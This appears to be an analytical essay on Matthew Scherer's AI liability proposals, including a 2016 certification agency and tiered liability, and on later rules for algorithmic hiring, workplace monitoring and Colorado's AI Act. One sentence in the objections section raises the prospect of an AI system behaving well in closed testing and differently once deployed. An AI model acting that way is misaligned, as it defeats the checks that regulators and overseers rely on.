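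Congress can design an agency from scratch, staff it with specialists and protect it from some of the pressure of elections. An agency can also investigate an industry and act before anyone gets hurt. Scherer acknowledged that agencies have weaknesses too. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and experts on current AI may not understand later systems. Federal rulemaking is also so slow that a product may cause harm or become obsolete before a rule covering it takes effect.

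Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case and have long experience dividing blame among several companies. But they have to wait for an injury and may take years to settle on a rule. They also get a skewed picture of a technology because lawyers choose cases that are likely to pay. Courts might hear a lot about self-driving cars and very little about systems that pose more risk. Jurors have to choose between experts hired by each side. Scherer therefore wanted Congress to set the goals, the agency to judge whether systems are safe, and the courts to decide who pays when a system causes harm.

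### How certification would work

Scherer wanted AIDA to begin by stating its purpose, which was to discourage AI that is unsafe, insecure, beyond human control or at odds with people's interests, and to encourage useful AI without those faults. The law would create an agency with two parts. The executive branch, with legislative approval, would appoint a board of governors to write the rules and hold public hearings. A certification staff of AI specialists would review individual systems. The board would also define AI and update the definition periodically, but Congress would have to ratify each version because the definition sets the limits of the agency's power.

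A developer would first test its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. Scherer suggested these rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. Tests that followed the rules would be exempt from strict liability. The developer would then apply for certification and hand over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and compare the system with published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, the system's goals, and the means of human control. It could certify a system for some uses only. New versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review, perhaps like the one for generic drugs.

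Parts of this procedure suit the software of 2016 better than today's models. The source code of a large language model reveals little about how the model will behave, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The agency could demand the weights as information relevant to safety. The limit on computing power is a bigger problem, since it could deny the testing exemption to the largest models, which probably need testing most.

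Certification would change what an injured person has to prove. If the system was certified, the victim would have to show negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If it was not, everyone who developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full damages from any of them. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that, since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has favored a test for design defects that is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A certified developer would therefore face roughly the standard that many courts already apply to design defects, so most of the pressure to apply for certification would come from the strict liability imposed on uncertified systems.

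The agency would also run a compensation fund, financed by its fees or by Congress. If a victim won a negligence case over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report on the failure, like those that federal investigators write after plane crashes. Programs already in commercial use twelve months before the law was enacted would normally be exempt, though the agency could set up a separate review for any that seemed dangerous.

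### A $1 million injury

Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of harm. Its developer is bankrupt and has no insurance, but the company that operates the system can pay. The outcome depends on whether the system was certified and, if so, whether anyone changed it afterwards.

| The system | Who pays under AIDA |
|---|---|
| Certified, and the operator was negligent | The operator pays its share or the full $1 million, depending on the state's ordinary rules |
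| Certified, and only the developer was negligent | The developer owes the money but cannot pay, so the victim gets little or nothing |
| Uncertified | The operator pays $1 million and has a nearly worthless claim against the developer |
| Certified, then modified by the operator | The operator pays $1 million, even if it was careful |
| Certified, then modified by the developer before delivery | The operator pays $1 million, because it ran a system outside the certificate |

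In the last two cases, a judge would hold a hearing before trial to determine whether the system still matched a certified version when it caused the harm. If it did not, the judge would identify when it changed. Companies involved only before the change would keep the protection of the negligence standard, and the others would face strict liability. To discourage such changes, the agency could withdraw this protection from a developer that sold a system without a license forbidding sellers to modify it. Scherer does not explain whether a system that changes itself by learning would still match its certificate.

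The second row of the table shows a flaw in the plan. The fund pays only if every private company involved in developing or operating the system is insolvent. In this case the operator is solvent, so the victim cannot use the fund, even though the operator owes nothing. If the operator were bankrupt too, the fund would make up the loss. Congress could fix this by letting victims use the fund whenever the negligent company cannot pay. Foreseeability would be harder to fix, because under a negligence standard the maker of a certified system could argue that nobody could have predicted what the system learned. Scherer raised that problem himself, and his strict liability rule removes much of it, but only for uncertified systems.

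### Objections

Danaher asked how an agency could certify a system as safe if its own designers cannot predict what it will do. Scherer offered a partial answer. An agency does not need to predict every action to check that a system stays within a fixed task or that a person can shut it down. The agency could also limit a certificate to settings where the system has done well. This answer is less convincing for a system's goals, which Scherer also wanted the agency to assess. A system might behave well in a closed test and differently outside it, and the article contains no method for detecting this.

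The industry might also capture the agency, so that it served the companies it oversees. Danaher, in his second post for IEET, mentioned the revolving door between regulators and industry. Under Scherer's proposal, the staff would come from the small group of people with AI experience, many of whom would have worked for the companies that apply for certification. Scherer replied that money buys influence in legislatures and courts as well, and that Congress can hold hearings, cut an agency's budget or take back its powers. His reply shows that capture is a general problem, but not that this agency would resist it.

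Scherer did more to deal with delay. The agency could change its testing rules at once and take public comments afterwards. A backlog would not keep products off the market, because companies could sell them without a certificate. But even a careful company would face strict liability while it waited for a certificate, and a large company could bear that more easily than a start-up.

Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth $1 billion might have a system with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $500 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend $100 million removing the risk, even though the public would gain far more than that. Joint and several liability helps if a richer company is also liable, but not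 if the damage exceeds what all the liable companies own. The compensation fund would not cover uncertified systems, and Scherer offered no solution to this problem within AIDA.

Danaher's other main objection was that some developers would be out of reach, such as those who live abroad or work in loose networks that never sell a product. Scherer would have relied on joint and several liability. A victim who cannot sue a foreign developer can sue the American company that sold or used the system, which gives that company a reason to demand a certificate. This works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AIDA applies to systems that companies offer "for commercial sale or use", so a developer that gives its model away might escape liability, although a business that used the model would not. If a private individual with no money used the model to cause harm, the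 victim would have nobody to sue who could pay damages.

### Other ways to make someone pay

Scherer presented AIDA as a starting point for discussion and listed several alternatives. The government could pay for safety research, as the law professor John McGinnis had proposed, and tort law could penalize developers who ignored the results. Congress could instead require approval before sale, make companies buy insurance, or force them to publish their code so outsiders could look for dangers. Scherer also suggested a "minimum wage" for AI systems that do human work, high enough to cover the harm they were likely to cause. The money would belong to the system, which would be a legal person that victims could sue.

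He developed these ideas on his Law and AI blog, and the Future of Life Institute republished many of the posts. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016) compared AI systems with corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners. Under traditional common law, the owner of a wolf is liable for any harm it does, but the owner of a chihuahua is generally liable only if they already knew the dog was dangerous. Courts could treat autonomous weapons like the wolf and systems with a good safety record like the chihuahua. In *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016), he worried that strict liability would lead companies to limit how much their systems can learn, and he suggested that legal personhood for those systems might one day protect their makers. AIDA would give makers some of that protection through certification. In *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?* (2016), he acknowledged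 that a system with its own assets could compensate victims, but he feared that no human would be accountable for it. He proposed in *Who’s to Blame (Part 6)* (2016) that courts presume the supervising commander negligent if an autonomous weapon commits an illegal act. He rejected strict liability in such cases because several officers may share the decision to use the weapon.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, a Nevada Law Journal article on the legal status of autonomous systems, opposed the law professor Shawn Bayern's method for giving software most of the powers of a legal person. Bayern had argued that existing law already allowed someone to set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Scherer thought courts would refuse to let such a company continue.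 Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that the statutes permit it and that courts in only one state would have to agree. He added that a founder could avoid the objection by creating two companies that own each other, so that each has a member.

### Reception and later proposals

Danaher called AIDA a clever proposal and thought it would probably be better than nothing, but he doubted that it would satisfy anyone who feared that AI might destroy humanity. Bayern criticized Scherer's later work on companies, not the certification agency.

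Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argued for strict liability without AIDA's exception for certified systems. She compared an AI system to an employee who cannot pay damages, so the person or company it works for must pay instead. She rejected making the system itself liable. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that increasingly autonomous AI fits poorly into the law's existing categories of person and object. The report *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) is closer to AIDA. It recommends lighter liability for demonstrably safer technologies, perhaps including future self-driving cars, and strict liability for some other AI harms. It also gives insurers a larger role, which was one of Scherer's alternatives.

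Some recent support has gone to a stricter model than Scherer's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development and preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation. Drug-style licensing protects better than AIDA against a disaster that no company could pay for. It also makes a wrongful rejection more serious, because the system could not be sold at all, whereas under AIDA its maker could still sell it and accept the risk of strict liability.

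## AI in hiring and the monitoring of workers

AIDA would have covered every kind of AI, whereas Scherer's later work concerns software that employers already use to screen job applicants and monitor staff. He could start from existing law on hiring, because American courts have judged employment tests under civil rights law since the early 1970s. In the South Carolina Law Review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, Scherer, King and Mrkonich (2019) asked how well that law fits tools that use data to learn which applicants to prefer. Scherer was still in private practice, and the article is quite sympathetic to employers.

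### Disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, bans disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It also bans disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paid departments to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test, which shut out a disproportionate number of Black workers. Neither requirement had a demonstrable link to job performance. The Court ruled that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

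A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The worker first shows that the test selects groups at significantly different rates. The employer must then prove that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by identifying another method that would meet the employer's needs and exclude fewer members of the disadvantaged group.

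For the first step, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978. An investigator divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful group. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact. It does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still show that the test is job-related. The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. Courts have usually preferred to check whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and the two methods can give different results.

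| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 49,500 | 0.99 | No | Yes |

Chance could easily explain a gap of two people between groups of ten applicants, while a gap of half a percentage point between groups of 100,000 is statistically significant only because the pool is so large. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that an employer cannot defeat evidence of a statistically significant gap by passing the four-fifths guideline. Hiring software can assess huge numbers of people, so Scherer and colleagues feared that employers would face lawsuits over trivial gaps. A good ratio of selection rates is also weak evidence of fairness, since a tool could select equal shares of men and women and still miss the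 most capable women.

### Correlation and job-relatedness

Machine learning makes the second step harder. Someone who writes a conventional test chooses each question for a reason and then checks whether good workers do well on it. A hiring algorithm searches the records of past employees for any features that correlate with success, whether or not anyone can explain the connection. Suppose an employer's best-rated workers are mostly of one race, and musical taste differs by race. An algorithm with data on those workers' listening habits might score applicants higher for liking the same music.

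*Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, Scherer's (2023) testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), described two ways this can go wrong. The tool may miss skills that the records do not capture, such as how well a marketing specialist gets on with people, which a résumé shows little about. The tool may also reward irrelevant features. If a company's best software engineers are mostly white men, a tool trained on their records will probably be less accurate for everyone else. The women it recommends may be the ones who most resemble the current engineers, even if other women are better at the work.

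Deleting race and sex from the data may not prevent discrimination. An algorithm might infer an applicant's sex from height, weight, college and recent clothing purchases. If it uses a complex neural network, even its developer may be unable to explain which features drove a score, which leaves the employer with little explanation to give a court.

Scherer and his co-authors acknowledged that an algorithm might find good predictors that people had overlooked, and the 1978 federal guidelines accept evidence that test scores correlate with properly chosen measures of performance. In 2023 Scherer asked the EEOC to declare that correlation alone does not make a tool job-related unless the employer can also explain why the features should predict ability to do the work. This request was narrower than a ban and seems sensible, though people are good at inventing explanations after the fact, and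 a weak one would not be much of a safeguard.

The 2019 article proposed changes to all three steps. Courts would ask whether a gap was unreasonably large, with statistical significance as only one factor. Employers could use a tool to reject applicants only for lacking abilities essential to the job, but could also count less important duties when ranking them. The third step would become harder for workers. For example, an employer's tool might select 50% of men and 30% of women, and a rejected woman's expert might build an equally accurate one that selects 45% and 40%. If the employer had never considered that alternative, a court could order it to change its tool, but the woman could not use the alternative to win damages for her rejection. Scherer and his co-authors reasoned that nobody can try every possible algorithm, but their rule would also give employers a reason not to look for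 alternatives.

Scherer and his coauthors wanted to protect employers who correct bias early, because a correction can itself be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because all ten candidates who scored high enough for promotion were white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, but it allowed employers to consider fairness between groups while designing a test. The article therefore proposed legal protection for two design methods. An employer could adjust a tool until it predicted performance about equally well in every group. Or it could train a second program to guess applicants' race or sex from the tool's data and penalize the tool whenever the guess was right, so that the tool learned to rely less on such clues. Forcing the tool to select each group at similar rates seemed legally riskier.

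### The Civil Rights Standards

Scherer's position became much stricter after he joined CDT. CDT's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), a model for legislators and companies, would require employers to look for less discriminatory methods and use them if they were valid. CDT wrote the Standards with the American Association of People with Disabilities, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Women's Law Center and Upturn. The Standards name no individual authors, but Scherer recommended them to the EEOC and to New York legislators.

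Under the Standards, a tool could measure only abilities essential to the job, and correlation alone would not prove that it did. A footnote gives the example of a résumé screener whose two best predictors of performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. An independent auditor would check each tool for discrimination and test whether it worked for each position, before its first use and at least once a year afterwards. The Standards would also ban tools that analyze facial movements, tone of voice or personality.

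Applicants would get a short notice explaining what the tool measures, what risks of discrimination earlier audits had found, and how to ask for an accommodation, such as a version that works with a screen reader. A person would have to review those requests. Applicants could refuse automated assessment and ask for human review or another method instead. An employer that rejected an applicant would have to identify the information behind the decision and let the applicant correct it. Vendors and employers would be jointly and severally liable for discrimination, the rule Scherer had proposed in 2016 for uncertified AI.

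Meeting these requirements would be expensive. The Standards apply to software and standardized tests, so an employer could avoid them by relying on a manager's impression from an interview. Scherer and his co-authors had described this problem in 2019. They wrote that after *Griggs*, fear of lawsuits drove many employers from formal tests back to personal judgment, which can be just as biased and leaves less evidence.

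### Voluntary principles

That history is part of the industry's case for voluntary principles. Vendors argue that their tools can reduce bias and find suitable people a recruiter would overlook. A tool also applies the same method to everyone and produces testable results. If binding rules make such tools too risky, applicants may face the prejudices of individual managers instead. Companies can also revise voluntary principles quickly as the technology changes.

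Scherer did not trust vendors to police themselves. He told the EEOC that some were lobbying to weaken existing protections while claiming to support civil rights, and he called their evidence "generally incomplete at best, and highly misleading at worst". He cited his own 2022 critique of how HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, explained its AI in a statement. He had written that the qualities HireVue claimed to measure had no firm connection to the duties of specific jobs.

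In *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace*, testimony to two New York State Assembly committees later in 2023, Scherer added that workers often do not know that software is evaluating them. This is a strong reason to doubt voluntary promises, because people cannot complain about a tool they do not know about. But binding rules do not automatically solve the problem, as New York City's experience shows.

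### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio between those rates, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it might still face a federal lawsuit. In theory, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers toward better ones.

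Scherer called the law "wholly inadequate" in his Assembly testimony. He objected that it gave workers no clear protections or meaningful disclosures, did not make companies comply with most discrimination laws, and did not address monitoring software.

*Null Compliance* (2024) identifies a further weakness in the law, which largely lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software, and one could avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters give more weight to experience. The Civil Rights Standards apply whenever a score is a factor in the decision, so they would cover both companies.

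For the study, 155 Cornell undergraduates searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13, or 3%. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. In 2023 the chair of the EEOC suggested that 83% of employers used some form of automated tool in hiring, which would be about 325 of the 391, but that figure includes tools outside the law's narrow definition. Some employers may have emailed their notices, posted an audit where the students could not find it, or still been looking for an auditor, and others may not have known about the law.

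Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law's fines could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination suit that costs far more. An employer that expected a bad result might rationally risk the fine rather than publish.

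In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's audit ran from July 2023 to June 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

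### Disabled workers and hiring tests

Local Law 144 audits do not cover disability. In *Screened Out*, a report for CDT, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) studied how 17 disabled people fared on computerized hiring tests. Eleven had or wanted hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they attempted up to eight simulated tests on two commercial test-preparation sites and then gave hour-long interviews. The tests included personality questionnaires, games and a video interview in which software analyzed facial expressions.

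Of the seven participants with vision disabilities, only two finished an arithmetic game that required clicking on equations around the screen, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. An employer using that game could reject a blind accountant who is excellent at arithmetic. Another test asked how the participant would respond to 18 workplace situations. Of the seven people with cognitive disabilities, one could not complete it and four scored in the bottom quarter. One site's only accommodation was 25% extra time, and the other offered none. A blind participant completed a balloon-inflating game by using software to read the screen as an image and simulate mouse clicks, which many applicants would not know how to do.

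The study gives good evidence that these barriers exist but cannot show how common they are. It had no comparison group of people without disabilities. On a test of recognizing emotions in photographs, for example, the 15 people who finished averaged 31.2 out of 100, but the test may be hard for everyone. Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that employers use identical versions of the tests, or find out how they use the scores. *Disqualified by Disability*, a later academic paper, presented the same 17-person study, so it is not independent confirmation.

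### Bossware

Once people have a job, their employers may use software to track their location, log their keystrokes or measure how fast they work. Scherer and other advocates call such software bossware. His Assembly testimony concentrated on its effects on health. Software that penalizes pauses discourages people from resting or using the toilet, and a faster pace increases the risk of injury from repeated movements. He also cited research on job strain, which arises when a job is demanding and the worker has little control over it. Researchers have linked job strain to depression and heart disease.

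That research supports only part of his argument, because a job can be stressful and tightly controlled without any software. Monitoring can also make work safer. Goldman (2026), a former federal labor official, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* that it can flag dangerous conditions. Goldman also referred to Scherer's 2021 report on bossware and gave an example of the harm he had in mind. Federal safety inspectors cited Amazon after a worker reported muscle and joint injuries related to the pace of work at a site.

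Scherer's privacy concerns extend to remote work, which brought more monitoring to office jobs during the pandemic, and to software that claims to detect emotions, which he considers scientifically dubious. He also wants the law to ban monitoring that violates the right to organize. Goldman explained that workers who know their employer tracks their movements may fear it will also notice if they start to discuss a union.

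Scherer would allow monitoring only if it has a legitimate and important purpose, is narrowly tailored to that purpose, and brings benefits that outweigh the risks to workers. A warehouse operator could probably track workers' locations to prevent forklift collisions, but would struggle to justify using the same data to time their toilet breaks. People could still disagree about how to weigh a company's gains against its workers' privacy. Scherer also wanted a flat ban on systems that harm health or safety, and he urged the Assembly to introduce its own version of S. 7623, a New York Senate bill on hiring tools and monitoring.

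### Federal law in late 2026

The EEOC's 2022 guidance on disability and hiring software advised employers to measure necessary abilities directly instead of relying on traits that correlate with them. In 2023 Scherer called the guidance "a great first step" and asked the commission to turn its advice into rules and enforce them. Goldman testified in February 2026 that the Trump administration had removed guidance on AI and that the EEOC had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact. The National Labor Relations Board's general counsel had also withdrawn a memo on monitoring that interferes with organizing.

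SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, explains in *Changes to Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact* that an executive order told agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims but could not remove them from Title VII. Workers and states can still sue. Suing alone is hard for a worker, though, because a rejected applicant does not normally know how many other people the tool rejected or which groups they belonged to.

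Congress has not filled the gap. The materials for Scherer's 2023 conference presentation, *Employment Law Issues With Artificial Intelligence*, included the No Robot Bosses Act, a Senate bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software for employment decisions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A year later, Goldman was still asking Congress to require disclosure, human oversight and checks for bias.

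Private lawsuits therefore matter more. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. *Old Law, New Bias* recounts that he had failed to get more than 100 jobs, which he blamed on Workday's algorithm discriminating by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The judge did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, which is how the Civil Rights Standards would classify vendors. The case became a collective action in May 2025 and was still going a year later, according to IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026). If the theory that Workday was an agent fails, applicants like Mobley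 may have to sue each employer separately, even when the same software rejected them every time.

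## Colorado's AI Act, other state laws and federal preemption

Rejected applicants cannot sue over a hiring tool, as Derek Mobley did, unless they know the employer used one. In 2024 Colorado passed the Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024), the first broad state law requiring companies to tell people when they use AI to help make decisions about them in employment and seven other fields. Scherer served on the task force that tried to revise the law. The state replaced it two years after passing it, without ever enforcing it.

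### What the 2024 law required

The law applied to AI systems that made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in them. It defined these as decisions with a significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, work, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on their price or terms. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the law's other requirements, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

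Suppose a Denver retailer with 200 employees bought software that scores job applicants. The developer would have had to tell the retailer what kind of data it had trained the software on, how it had tested for discrimination and the software's known limits. The retailer would have had to run a risk management program, assess the software's impact every year and notify applicants before making a decision. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, with a person reviewing the appeal if technically feasible. A company that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

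Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but worried that it might "tamper innovation and deter competition", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*. He, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, then published a letter promising to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026.

### Scherer on the task force

The revision began with a task force of 26 people, including four legislators. Scherer and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports were both members. On 20 December 2024 they presented the views of public interest and consumer groups, and three business associations spoke the same day, according to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025).

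The *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a set of slides from CDT, Consumer Reports and 11 other labor, consumer and civil rights groups, probably comes from that meeting. The slides have no date or presenter's name, but they quote a Texas bill whose draft became public only at the end of October, after CDT's earlier appearance before the task force on 21 October. They give the coalition's positions, and Scherer may not have agreed with all of them.

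The coalition liked the law's notices, explanations, appeals and impact assessments. It also warned that many of the provisions industry wanted to change were already compromises, and that if legislators reopened them, labor and consumer groups would push for changes in the opposite direction.

### Which systems to cover

Under the 2024 law, an AI system's output was a "substantial factor" if it helped someone make a decision and could change the outcome. The main alternative was a narrower test, such as "controlling factor".

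Businesses reasonably objected to the broad test, because almost any software can influence a decision. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to shorten a résumé may be swayed by what it leaves out, and the employer might then have to complete an impact assessment for a tool it considers a typing aid. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told legislators that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software because more and more software uses it. In comments on the later law, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) wanted regulators to presume that the law doesn't cover general-purpose tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

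The coalition answered that companies have good reason to hide their use of these systems, because the systems are unpopular and attract regulators. Under a narrow test, an employer could decide privately that its managers have the final say, even if they approve whatever the software recommends. It would then disclose nothing, and outsiders would not know there was anything to challenge. The coalition cited New York City's Local Law 144, which it said companies had "almost totally ignored". The study behind that claim could not show how many employers were breaking the law, but that uncertainty supports the coalition's argument.

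In his testimony, Weiser suggested that deployers might begin by disclosing that they use AI in consequential decisions, without having to carry out costly impact assessments. This could be a compromise, because companies have less reason to fight a broad test if meeting it only requires them to give a short notice.

### Reasonable care or a ban

The duty of reasonable care was a negligence standard, like the one AIDA would have applied to certified systems. The coalition instead wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. It pointed out that American law has prohibited unintentional discrimination for half a century, even when the employer was careful. It argued that the law should not be more lenient with software, since one biased system can affect millions of people.

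The advantage of a duty of care is that companies know what they have to do. A retailer that tests its software and follows the developer's instructions may still get results that differ between groups in ways it could not have foreseen. Under a ban, it might not learn that it had broken the law until somebody sued.

The coalition also worried too much that the duty of care would weaken existing law. SB 24-205 did not affect other legal claims, and the presumption of reasonable care applied only when the attorney general sued under the Act. A rejected applicant could still have brought a disparate impact case, in which reasonable care is no defense. The duty's real weakness was that it added little for victims who could already sue.

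### Exemptions and enforcement

An early version of the bill let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". The final version limited this to trade secrets and legally protected information, and a deployer that withheld anything had to tell the consumer and give its basis for doing so. The coalition considered even this exemption unnecessary, because the law required nothing that could plausibly be a trade secret. That argument is persuasive for the general descriptions the law required, but less so for the coalition's own amendments, which would have put a system's logic and key parameters on a public web page, where competitors could copy them and applicants could learn to game the system.

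Deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to run a risk program, carry out assessments or publish a statement about their systems, provided they used the software as intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to send notices and hear appeals. A ten-person company can hardly evaluate an algorithm, and the algorithm's developer is better placed to do so. Weiser also wanted to exempt young start-ups that develop AI. The coalition replied that other civil rights laws have much lower thresholds, and that the exemption should not cover companies that use AI on large numbers of people. The second point is a good one, because the number of people affected is a better guide to the possible harm than the number of staff. A property manager with 12 employees might screen 20,000 rental applications a year.

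The parties also disagreed about when a company should avoid a penalty by fixing a violation. The 2024 law gave a defense to companies that found a violation through testing, feedback or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. This rewards companies for looking for problems. The coalition would have limited the defense to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered. The last condition seems self-defeating. If a company found a problem through ordinary testing, the attorney general could argue that reasonable diligence was clearly enough to uncover it, and the company would lose the defense because of the testing that the defense was meant to reward.

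Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. The coalition wanted consumers and local district attorneys to be able to sue too, because states had rarely enforced their privacy laws. Businesses had reason to worry about class actions over a badly worded notice. But Attorney General Weiser told the legislature that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He was arguing for reducing those duties, but the challenge is just as good a reason to let other people enforce them.

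### Deadlock and replacement

The task force reported in February 2025 and sorted the proposed changes into four groups:

- A few minor changes had apparent consensus.
- Others needed more time to settle the details, such as a clearer list of consequential decisions and the timing of impact assessments.
- A third group depended on trade-offs between sections. The definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, was tied to the dispute over companies' duties to prevent it.
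- On the last group the two sides firmly disagreed. It included the substantial factor test, the duty of care, trade secrets, the small business exemption and the right to cure.

The task force made no substantive recommendation on the last group. Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the Act that spring, but Weiser called it inadequate and asked for a one-year delay, and the bill failed. In August, industry and consumer groups backed rival bills in a special session, and legislators postponed the Act to June 2026. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) blames business lobbying for the postponement. Polis then convened a working group.

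Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the Act. It argued that the Act violated free speech and equal protection, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case, objecting that the Act compelled and authorized discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Act did exempt the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

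The court paused enforcement on 27 April. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the pause was not a ruling on the merits, since a new bill was likely to replace the law. That bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), appeared on 1 May and passed within two weeks. Only one senator and six representatives voted against it on the final readings, according to the legislature's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

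| Issue | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Output helps with a decision and could change the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year | None |
| Trade secrets | Exempt, but the deployer must tell the consumer and give a basis | Exempt, but the deployer must tell the consumer |
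| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Right to cure | Defense for companies that find and fix a violation and follow a risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix a violation after notice, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The coalition did better on the law's scope than on its requirements. The new law covers software that ranks, scores or recommends people if this affects the outcome, even when a manager makes the final decision. It also has no exemption for small deployers. But it drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that belonged to the coalition, criticized these losses and the number of exempt industries. Rejected applicants can still ask for a human review, but only "to the extent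 commercially reasonable", which gives companies grounds to refuse.

Enforcement also looks under-resourced. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The new law confirms that people can sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, but a court must divide fault between the companies. If a developer was 70% to blame for $1 million of harm and went bankrupt, a job applicant might collect only $300,000 from the employer, unless existing law already made the companies jointly liable. This is much weaker than the joint and several liability in CDT's Civil Rights Standards. But the law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which prevents powerful vendors from shifting their liability to customers.

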